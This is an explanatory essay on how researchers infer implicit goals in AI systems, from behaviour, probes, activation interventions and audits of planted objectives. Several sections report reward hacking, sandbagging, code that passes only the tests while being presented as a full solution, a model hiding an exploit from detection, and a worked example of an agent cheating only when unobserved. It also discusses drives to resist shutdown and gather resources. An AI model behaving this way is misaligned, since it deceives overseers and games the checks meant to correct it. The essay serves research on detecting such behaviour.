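A system's mistakes may follow a pattern that we don't know. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R combined with a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour p(R) and has to infer both R and p from it.

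There is a proof that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. It is easy to construct such pairs of reward function and planner for a mouse that always takes the path to the cheese.

| Reward for the cheese path | Reward for the other path | Planner | What the mouse does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Takes the path with the highest reward | Takes the cheese path |
| −1 | 0 | Takes the path with the lowest reward | Takes the cheese path |
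| 0 | 0 | Takes the cheese path whatever the rewards are | Takes the cheese path |

A mouse that always goes toward cheese might like cheese and choose well, or it might hate cheese and always do the opposite of what would suit it. Both descriptions fit the same behavior in every corridor the mouse could enter, so watching it in more environments wouldn't tell us which is correct.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest description doesn't work, although most people would do so and reject the second as contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Turning the first description into the second takes only two minus signs, so their programs are almost the same length. They also argue that the descriptions people find reasonable, with real preferences and a realistic set of biases, are more complex than empty ones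 like the third. Part of this argument is informal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

The choice between these descriptions matters even if they all predict the same behaviour now, because their predictions will differ once somebody improves the planner. If we taught the second mouse to choose well, it would start avoiding cheese. Developers often improve the planning of AI systems, so they have a practical reason to know which part of a system's behaviour comes from its goal and which from its limitations.

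Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about planning that can't be learned from any amount of behaviour. People make such assumptions when they judge one another's mistakes, and they often agree. MacDermott and colleagues' measure assumes that a system makes mistakes at random and makes worse ones less often. This rules out the perverse mouse if we use the version with the minus sign, but it causes systematic mistakes to be misread as preferences. A coding agent that always forgets to handle empty input would appear to prefer programs that crash on empty input.

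### Predicting behaviour in a new setting

An observer who knows a system's goal may still be unable to predict its behaviour in a new setting, even if the system plans perfectly, because its behaviour also depends on what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can infer about behaviour in new settings. They assume that the system maximises a known utility according to its own world model, and that this model is correct about the effects of each decision in the training environment.

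One example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments. In training, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, so the system chooses treatment 1. We then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at a level that 40 per cent of the training patients had naturally.

Among those 40 per cent, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. They therefore contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 to treatment 1's advantage. The training data do not show how the other 60 per cent would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure. They could contribute anything from −0.6 to 0.6, so the system may believe that treatment 1's overall advantage is anywhere between

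0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 and 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8.

Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that match the training data exactly. In one, treatment 1 would work for 80 per cent of the new patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the other, treatment 1 would work for 40 per cent and treatment 0 for 80 per cent. We can't tell from the system's past behaviour which model it has learned, so we can't predict which treatment it will choose.

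The prediction becomes possible if the new setting is familiar enough. If a share q of the training patients had the relevant blood pressure, and the two treatments worked the same way for them as before, treatment 1's advantage would be at least 0.5q − (1 − q). This is positive when q is more than two-thirds, so we could be sure the system would choose treatment 1. Watching the system in several environments also narrows the range. But Bellot and colleagues prove that past behaviour can't rule out any decision if the system has information that something has changed and nobody knows how it changed.

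The most relevant case for implicit goals is a system that has learned to pursue a substitute for the intended outcome. Suppose the medical system maximises its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure at least 90 per cent of the time when that measure indicates that a patient is healthy. Treatment 1's advantage by the system's notion could then be anywhere from −0.64 to 0.82. If we can't assume any connection between the system's notion and the official measure, the range is −1 to 1, and we learn nothing about the advantage.

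These results are less pessimistic than they may look, because the bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, however strange. An observer can exclude many of these models if they know something about how blood pressure affects the disease and can assume that the system has learned it. Richens and colleagues' theorem was more encouraging because the observer could choose the agent's goals, whereas here the observer can only watch a system pursue one fixed goal.

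### Separating willingness from ability

A language model's failure to reach a goal is ambiguous evidence about whether it has that goal. As *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out, a system that keeps failing may be pursuing the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it by

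GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result).

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Picking blocks at random gives an average height of 15 cm, and the model could average 18 cm if it fully used its abilities. If it actually averages 17 cm, it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15), or about 0.67. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it fully uses the abilities it has.

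To find out what a model can do, Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and tested the model on each one separately. They then simulated how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every subtask as well as it had in isolation.

The four tasks took place in a simple text world with three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but the readings were noisy. A single reading of a 9 cm block is typically off by about 0.9 cm, and averaging nine readings reduces the error to about 0.3 cm.

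- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: work out the two towers and also build them, while one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

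In March and April 2025, the researchers tested eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI, Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind, and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. They ran each model 30 times for each combination of task and number of blocks.

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, though even they seemed to fall slightly short of 1 on the information-gathering and combined tasks, by a gap within the margin of error. Several models got full marks on cognitive effort. On plan and execute, no model built perfect towers, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers when that was the only task, but they did no better than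 the others when they also had to plan, which lowered their scores.

The clearest sign of slacking was that every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger job than when it was the whole job. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and went ahead without them, and its towers were worse than they could have been.

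One possible explanation is that models get worse as the text they have to track gets longer. Everitt and colleagues tested this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single long conversation. With the partial exception of Gemini 1.5 Flash, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the main cause.

They also tried encouraging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" on the information-gathering task, or telling it that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved the results and discouragement made them worse, especially with five blocks. But even with encouragement, the model fell far short of what its abilities allowed. They tested only one model on one task, so we don't know how much prompts matter elsewhere.

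The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except among the Gemini models, the order was similar in a separate test of whether a model would rebuild a tower after it fell. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. That is plausible for stacking blocks, but they say establishing it would take hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

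Their method depends on the model knowing how to combine the subtasks. On three of the four tasks, all the models needed a hint that their first idea for arranging the blocks might not be the best. If a model doesn't realise this, the formula would count its lack of skill as a lack of effort. The experiment also left out models that reason at length before they answer, because those models often made up the environment's replies. All eight models tested are now at least 18 months old, so the results demonstrate the method better than they describe current agents.

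The experiment measures how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, so it can't be used to identify a goal that nobody stated. A low score could still be a clue to one. Everitt and colleagues suggest that training may have taught models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, and a model with that aim would take few measurements. But a model that was lazy without having any such aim would get the same score. We could distinguish the two by making repeated measurements quick and easy, for example by letting the model request 20 readings with one command. A model that was trying to be brief should then take more readings.

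Other tests measure whether a goal lasts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari that checks whether a system keeps its goal when instructions are ambiguous, when somebody tries to divert it, and over many turns of conversation. The lowest rating is for systems that only react, and the next is for systems that can restate a goal but are easily diverted from it. A high rating isn't always desirable, since an agent that keeps its goal when a malicious stranger tries to change it might also keep it when its user does. A useful test would therefore record who was trying to change the goal.

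### Is there anything objective to measure?

Rajcic and Søgaard think all these measures depend too much on how the observer sets up the problem. Some of their objections are easier to answer than others.

Rajcic and Søgaard first imagine a mouse in a grid without any cheese. Every path is equally good for getting cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. The measure proposed by MacDermott and colleagues gives this mouse a score of 0, as it does whenever a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score in that grid, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed. This is true, but it isn't a serious problem if the score measures evidence. A grid without cheese provides no evidence about a mouse's interest in cheese, and adding cheese would solve this.

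A stone that "craves" cheese but can't move raises a similar problem, since its behaviour is both random and the best it can manage. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that Everitt and colleagues' method might handle such cases by taking ability into account. For the stone, the formula gives 0/0, which is undefined. That seems right, because nobody could learn anything about a stone's goals from its behaviour.

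Their objection about the exact content of a goal is harder to answer. An experimenter can swap the cheese for cream cheese, or for cheese that the mouse can eat only tomorrow, but some finer distinction will always remain untested. For safety, we often don't need to test every distinction. Someone who uses a coding agent needs to know whether it will break the program to pass a test. Whether the agent's goal is to pass the tests or to please whoever reads the results doesn't matter until those two goals lead to different actions.

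Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is strongest when several agents interact. For example, if two mice compete for one piece of cheese and one moves away from it, that mouse may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Without knowing which, the second mouse can't choose its move well, and an observer can't score the first mouse well. The existing measures assume that the rest of the world responds with fixed probabilities, but here each mouse's best move depends on the other's strategy. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions, and the observer has to assume in advance whether the mice are cooperating or competing.

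An experimenter can avoid this problem by making the second mouse follow a fixed script. The second mouse is then part of the environment, and the first mouse's score is well defined again, but only for that script. We might test a purchasing agent against a scripted seller and still learn little about how it would deal with another company's agent that adapts to it.

Two observers who agree on the outcomes, the candidate goals and the test situations will calculate the same score for goal-directedness, so the score is objective in that sense. But Rajcic and Søgaard are right that somebody has to choose all three. They propose running many agents together in realistic simulations and recording how they behave, without first deciding what their goals are. This could reveal harmful behaviour that nobody had thought to look for. We would still have to predict what the agents will do outside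 the simulation, though, and a goal that fits their behaviour is one of the few things that lets us do that.

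## Can a goal be found inside a neural network?

Because behaviour usually fits several goals, researchers also look for goals in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Suppose a network steers a delivery robot to a charging point. To show that the charging point is the network's goal, researchers should be able to read the robot's destination from the activations. If they change the activations to represent another place, the robot should find its way there instead. Both tests should also work on the same activations in other buildings and when a corridor is blocked.

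Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from them. If a probe can predict the charger's position, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. A network that recognises animals may encode the colour of the grass behind them without this affecting its answer. A powerful probe may also compute the position from simpler information in the activations. And a robot that avoided chargers would need to encode their positions just as much as one that sought them. A probe alone therefore can't show that the charger is a goal, but changing the activations and watching where the robot goes can help.

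Other probes are designed to detect goal-directedness in general. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, Xu and Rivera trained classifiers in 2024 to tell apart the activations of models trained with sparse and dense feedback, and treated sparse feedback as the mark of goal-directedness. Sparse feedback comes rarely, for example only when a robot reaches the end of a maze, while dense feedback comes at nearly every step. Such a classifier could succeed by detecting any difference the two kinds of training leave behind, and it would not identify the goal.

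### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

The most complete evidence of this kind comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from reward, without being given a planning procedure or a model of its rules.

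Bush and colleagues guessed that if the network planned, it would track, for each square of the board, the direction from which the player would next enter it, if at all, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. They trained probes to predict both directions from the 32 numbers that a layer of the network holds for that square. These probes were too simple to solve the puzzle themselves, and they did far better than probes that received the board directly.

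When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps at the start, the probes predicted its later moves better, as they should if the network was using the time to plan. Taufeeque and colleagues had also found that networks of this type play better when they get extra time to compute.

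To find out whether the plans controlled the player, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. For each possible prediction k, a probe has learned a list of weights wₖ. The researchers added these weights to the network's activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

They used this to mark squares on the short route as ones the player would never enter, and to mark the start of the long route with the direction that led along it. In a second set of levels, they did the same for a box's route. They counted an intervention as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added weights of a similar size from untrained probes.

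| Layer changed | Player took the long route: trained probe | Player took the long route: untrained probe | Box took the long route: trained probe | Box took the long route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

Results for the untrained probes varied widely, but the trained ones did better in every layer. Bush and colleagues also saw the network form plans in levels unlike any in its training, including ones with extra boxes or with walls that appeared and disappeared. This is good evidence that a network can learn to plan without anyone designing it to, which Hubinger and colleagues had argued only in theory in 2019.

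However, the researchers changed only the network's route to its goal. The network still pushed every box onto a target. To find the goal, they could try to make the network represent an empty square as a target and see whether it pushed a box there. Even that might change only how the network represents the board. Every level of Sokoban has the same objective, so the network may have no separate record of it. The objective could be built into the way the network searches, much as a calculator that can only add doesn't need to store an instruction to add.

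Language models also appear to prepare for later outputs. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues reported that a model writing verse chose a rhyming word before writing the line that would end with it. The equivalent intervention is to replace the planned word inside the network and check whether the model writes a different line that leads naturally to the new word. A planned rhyme is a target in a modest sense because it guides the words before it, but it lasts for only one line.

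Sen Sharma and colleagues came closer to isolating a goal with their transplants in code-writing models, though only a goal that a user had stated explicitly. The transplants redirected the model's behaviour and worked in more than one programming language.

### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Raghu Arghal and colleagues, looks for a goal in a language model navigating a grid. The model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, released in 2025, received a text map showing its position, the goal and the walls, and chose one step at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids, which ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from open rooms to mazes.

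About 97 per cent of the model's moves were on a shortest path to the goal on the smallest grids, compared with 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. The model therefore didn't seem to rely on a habit such as always heading right, which would have failed when the goal moved to the left.

Arghal and colleagues then trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the activations at the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason. The probe predicted whether each square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, and was right about 70 per cent of the time. It did best on the 11-by-11 grids, where it was right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for a simpler, linear probe. The reconstructed maps showed walls poorly and often marked several squares around the goal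 as the goal. But the probe's single best guess for the goal's location was, on average, less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

The blurred map might explain some of the model's mistakes. If a robot walks away from the charger because it thinks the charger is elsewhere, it may still be trying to reach it. The researchers calculated the best moves on each reconstructed map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

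That figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. In an open room, two of the four possible moves bring you closer to a goal that lies diagonally from you, so even an inaccurate map will make many wrong moves look right. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed maps did (87 per cent against 83 per cent, averaged across grid sizes). If those maps had captured what the model believed, we would expect them to predict its moves better than the real grid. Arghal and colleagues suggest that picking a single square for the goal ignores the model's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate squares, the maps fitted its moves better than the real grid did. But allowing more candidates also makes more moves count as correct, so some improvement was guaranteed.

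Another probe was designed to predict the model's next ten moves all at once. It used activations taken either before or after the model reasoned about its next step.

| What the probe had to predict | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

Reasoning made the next move easier to read but the longer sequence and the map harder, with accuracy for the map falling from 75 to 60 per cent. Arghal and colleagues interpret this as a shift from describing the surroundings to choosing an action. The figures fit that interpretation, but by the end of its reasoning the model has normally written down its next move, so the probe should be able to read it. Random guessing is also an easy standard to beat for five moves, because paths often continue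 in a straight line and a probe that had only learned which sequences are common would do better than chance.

The researchers also tested whether changing the activations would redirect the model. They took pairs of small grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal and that called for different moves, then copied activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. The move changed only when they copied all the layers at once, at either the text of the grid or the last token before the answer.

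Neither successful intervention isolates a goal. Copying every layer at the text of the grid is much like giving the model the other grid to read. Copying every layer just before the answer transfers a decision that the model has already made. Arghal and colleagues conclude that the relevant information is spread across layers and describe the causal link between these representations and behaviour as an open challenge. Their probes show that the model represents the goal's approximate location, which it needs for the task. But the experiment has not found a representation that researchers can change to send the model somewhere else.

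### The useless key

The goal on those grids was explicit because it was in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues also looked for signs of a goal that was not in the prompt. They first put a locked door across the path and a key elsewhere in the grid. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Then they removed the door but left the key, which now had no use.

The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs. Of the moves that took it off a shortest path, 75 per cent were towards the key. But about 97 per cent of all its moves were on a shortest path, so only about 2 per cent strayed towards the key. Some of those would happen by accident, since roughly half the possible wrong moves bring the model closer to any given object.

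In a third version, two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent on the same grids without a key. With about 100 runs of each kind, this four-point difference could easily be chance, so there is little evidence that the key made the model less successful.

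The 67.3 per cent is more striking, because a model with no preference between the paths would take one of them that often in fewer than one in 1,000 such experiments. But the model might have preferred that path even without the key, for example because it tends to go right before it goes down. The paper doesn't report how often the model took the same path when the key was missing. If it did so half the time, the key added about 17 percentage points, but if it did so 65 per cent of the time, the key added only about 2.

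The paper reports that runs with and without a key shared, on average, 65.6 per cent of all the squares that either run visited. Arghal and colleagues treat this as a sign that the key substantially changed the model's behaviour. But the model chooses its moves partly at random, so two runs without a key would also differ, and we would need to know by how much to judge the key's effect.

If the key does attract the model, the cause may be an association learned in training, as Arghal and colleagues suspect, because keys in games nearly always help the player make progress. The prompt could also explain it. In all three versions, the instructions stated that keys unlock doors and that, if a door blocks the path, the agent must pick up the key before opening it. The model might have overlooked that condition and concluded that it should always fetch the key, especially since the researchers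 had set it to reason only briefly.

The claim that the model has an implicit goal of collecting keys is stronger than an explanation based on an association or a misread prompt. It predicts that the model would walk around a new wall to get the key, even in games with different instructions. An association might produce only a slight pull when the key is close. A misread prompt could produce a determined search for the key, but the search should stop once researchers delete the sentences about doors. These tests don't require looking inside the network, though that would help. The map probe had no category for keys, so it couldn't show whether the model represented the key in the same way as the goal. For now, a small pull towards an object that the prompt describes as useful is weak evidence of a goal.

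### Hunting for objectives that researchers planted

When a model acts on a grid, researchers know which objects it might be pursuing, but an auditor examining a new language model has no list of possible goals. To test whether auditing can work, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025. They gave a language model a reward-hacking objective and trained it to conceal it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained, and three of them found the objective. In a later test by Taylor and colleagues, models deliberately performed below their ability, which is called sandbagging. Auditors who could only send inputs and read outputs (black-box access) failed to identify the sandbagging models.

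Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced them with AI agents that investigated the same model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this to 56 models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and planted each one in four ways. They trained the model either on conversations that showed the behaviour or on documents that described it, and then used either a milder or a stronger method to train it not to confess.

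The investigator was an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model, and in most tests it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. This standard is generous, since a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was true.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
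| Chat, plus a helper that collects the model's continuations of many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that makes the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools didn't look inside the network. White-box tools, which do, raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models to audit, those trained on documents and then given the milder training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations, and made the results slightly worse where the training against confessing was stronger. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than about two percentage points.

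In one failure especially relevant to coding agents, the investigator missed that some of the models had learned to deal with impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases, then presenting it as a full solution. A sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that people can interpret, picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this clue, the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Even after a relevant representation is found, somebody still has to guess what the model does with it.

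Steering towards honesty, which shifts a model's activations in a direction that normally accompanies honest answers, failed for a different reason. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads. An intervention can therefore mislead an investigator by creating a behaviour instead of revealing it.

Many of the behaviours that Sheshadri and colleagues planted are habits rather than goals. A model that becomes more excitable as a conversation continues need not be pursuing any outcome. The behaviour closest to a goal is steering conversations with the secret aim of making the user attached to the model. A high score on the whole benchmark therefore doesn't show that a tool can find goals.

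Newer tools have done better at finding what researchers planted. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains language models to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. These oracles beat earlier white-box tools at uncovering what models had learned to keep secret. In one case, an oracle detected from a model's response to an innocuous prompt that the model's training had included risky financial advice, though this required comparing its activations with those of the original model. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) instead trains models to report the behaviours they have learned. AuditBench's investigator did better with this tool than with any earlier black-box or white-box tool.

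In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers gave two models three hidden objectives each. One was to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, and another was to argue for the ancient theory that planets move in small circles upon larger ones. The researchers found features that responded most strongly to text directly naming the planted objective, such as phrases recommending the mousse. But they collected activations while the models were already writing about these subjects, when a feature for mousse would be active even in a model without the objective. They also chose prompts that they knew would bring out each objective, which an auditor who didn't know the objective couldn't do.

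Planted objectives may be easier to find than those that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that the narrow training used to plant an objective changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A goal that developed gradually over months of training on many kinds of work might not leave such a concentrated trace.

### Motives that nobody planted

Developers have begun to look for unplanted motives as well. One of their tools is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced. One model receives an activation h and describes it in words. A second model sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing an estimate ĥ. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error,

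‖h − ĥ‖².

Nobody has to supply a list of possible goals or examples of correct descriptions. This avoids a limitation of probes, which can detect only what they were trained to detect.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports how developers used the method while training Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. They found cases in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In another case, a model had cleaned up after exploiting a system, and the autoencoder described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

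These are some of the most direct signs so far of motives that no researcher planted, but they depend on the descriptions being accurate. The training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the activation, whether or not it is true. If the describing model always used "hiding from a grader" for activations that really represented a formal style of writing, the second model could learn this code and reconstruct the activations perfectly. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not classify even an implausible description as false, such as one about dogs when the text is a recipe, because it might be a true account of the underlying computation. A plausible description is equally hard to confirm just by reading it.

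*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* introduces tests modelled on the work of auditors. One checks whether a description reveals that the audited model internally represents having made something up, and another checks whether a description can distinguish errors caused by a misleading hint from other errors. Good results would be a reason to trust the descriptions more, but the tests concern what a model knows and why it made a mistake, not what it is trying to achieve.

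A model could also think about a grader without having the goal of pleasing it, just as a student may know that an essay will be marked and still write what they would have written anyway. To test for the goal, researchers could suppress the activations that the autoencoder describes as being about a grader and see whether the model's work changes. They could then strengthen the same activations in unrelated tasks. If the model's goal is a good grade, it should start to favour whatever a grader would notice, even when this makes the result less useful to the person who asked for it.

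## How do implicit goals show themselves as capability grows?

A system that cares only about its grade will do honest work as long as that is the best way it can find to get a good one. If it gains more possible actions, plans further ahead or learns how the grading works, the same goal may lead it to behave differently. Greater capability can therefore expose a goal that was there all along, though the goal can become hidden again at a still higher level of capability.

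### One goal at three levels of ability

In an invented example, three coding agents all have the goal of passing a set of tests and always do whatever they expect to work best. An honest attempt at the program passes 60 per cent of the time. Rewriting the tests produces a pass 95 per cent of the time, but a reviewer checks half of all runs and fails any in which the agent has changed the tests.

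The weakest agent can only submit code, so it makes an honest attempt. Nobody could tell it apart from an agent whose goal is to write working programs.

The middle agent can also edit the tests, but it doesn't know about the reviewer. It expects to pass 95 per cent of the time by cheating, so it cheats in every run. The reviewer catches it half the time, so the agent's real pass rate is 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5 per cent, which is lower than the weakest agent's.

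The strongest agent can tell which runs the reviewer will check. It works honestly in those, which are half the total, and passes 60 per cent of them. In the other half it rewrites the tests and passes 95 per cent, so its overall pass rate is 77.5 per cent.

| What the agent can do | How it behaves | Pass rate | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in code | Works honestly | 60% | No cheating |
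| Also edit the tests | Always cheats | 47.5% | Cheating in every run he checks |
| Also tell which runs he will check | Cheats only when unobserved | 77.5% | No cheating |

An agent that wanted working programs would make an honest attempt at every level of capability. The two goals are therefore easiest to tell apart at intermediate levels, when a system can cheat but doesn't yet know how to hide it. If the strongest agent knew that the reviewer existed but couldn't predict which runs he would check, honest work would again be its best option, since 60 per cent is higher than 47.5 per cent.

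Real models are harder to compare than these agents because developers retrain them between generations. A newer model that cheats more may have a new goal as well as new abilities. To isolate the effect of ability, researchers would have to give a single model more tools, time or information without retraining it.

### Omohundro's drives

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm, because most goals give a system reasons to want the same few things. An agent that wants to pass tests will pass more of them with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire computers. If someone switches it off or gives it another goal, it will pass fewer, so it has a reason to prevent both. These are instrumental goals, which a system pursues only because they help it reach another goal.

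Omohundro called such tendencies drives and expected sufficiently advanced AI of any design to have them "unless explicitly counteracted". His list includes drives to model and improve the system's own operation, turn vague goals into a utility function, protect that function from changes, protect the system itself, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. In the transcript of a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009) applied the argument to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system".

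He also expected systems to protect whatever measures their success from corruption. An agent whose goal is to write working programs has a reason to keep its tests accurate, because a false pass would mislead it, while an agent whose goal is only to pass has a reason to corrupt them. Tampering with the scorer is therefore evidence about which goal an agent has.

The argument applies only if the system is already pursuing an outcome, foresees how more resources or continued operation would help, and has some way to get them with acceptable downsides. Even then, some goals don't produce the usual drives. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a goal to use as few resources as possible. It also describes a hypothetical case in which two AIs have the same goal and the weaker one destroys itself to make way for the stronger, because its survival no longer serves that goal.

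The strength of these drives depends heavily on how long the task lasts. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody will interrupt an agent. An agent with a one-day task gains almost nothing by guarding against interruption, but one that has to keep a website online for a year has a strong reason to do so, because its chance of avoiding interruption all year is only 0.99³⁶⁵, or 2.6 per cent. Training on tasks that last hours or days also does little to reward plans that take years to produce benefits. The power-seeking theorems, which made part of Omohundro's argument precise, also apply only to far-sighted agents.

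Self-improvement is the drive least relevant to current systems, because a language model doesn't normally rewrite its own weights while it works. The drives to gather resources and avoid interruption don't require that ability, so we can look for them in today's agents.

### More coherent or more erratic?

Omohundro expected AI systems to become more consistent as they improved. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in language models. They collected a model's preferences between outcomes in separate queries and tested whether a single utility function could describe them all.

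A model asked to compare outcomes two at a time has no obvious need to be consistent. With three outcomes, there are eight possible sets of answers, and two of them are circular (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), so a model that answered at random would contradict itself a quarter of the time. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of current models were highly coherent and that this coherence emerged with scale. They concluded that value systems had emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were disturbing, including cases in which a model valued itself above humans. They propose methods for studying and controlling such values.

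Coherent answers are weak evidence of a goal. A larger model has learned more about how people rank outcomes, and it could use this knowledge to answer consistently without acting on the ranking. A test that makes a model choose one outcome every time also can't detect the gaps in preference that Thornley describes, since a model with no preference still has to answer.

A better test would give the model a task in which it could bring about an outcome it had ranked highly, but only by doing the task less well. Marks and colleagues' coin-toss experiment came a little closer to this, because the model's preference for one task changed what it wrote when nobody had asked for its opinion.

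The opposite prediction comes from the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who suggested in 2023 that as entities become more intelligent, their behaviour becomes more of a "hot mess", meaning that a single goal describes it less well. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) tests this on the errors that AI models make, using the standard formula

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a system's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around their own average. Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 13 has a bias of 3 and a variance of 0. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has a bias of 0 and a variance of 9. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the constant answer could come from consistently pursuing a wrong objective, while the scattered answers look more like accidents. The paper calls the share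 of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

The clearest result is that when models reasoned for longer, variance made up more of their error, even after the researchers allowed for task difficulty. Larger models tended to fail more consistently than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were less consistent or about as consistent. In an artificial environment the researchers built to check the pattern, variance came to make up most of the remaining error as models grew.

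These results count against the idea that every gain in ability makes a system pursue some goal more single-mindedly. But variance can make up a larger share of a system's error even when the system becomes more reliable, with both bias and variance falling. If bias² falls from 9 to 1 and variance falls from 3 to 1.5, variance rises from 25 to 60 per cent of the error.

The formula also counts occasional cheating as mostly variance. Suppose an agent cheats in 30 per cent of its runs, always skilfully. If we score a run 1 when the agent cheats and 0 when it doesn't, and the right score is 0, then bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and variance is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Variance makes up 70 per cent of the error, yet the agent may pursue its goal with perfect consistency within each dishonest run. Its good behaviour in most other runs does little to help someone whose computer it attacks.

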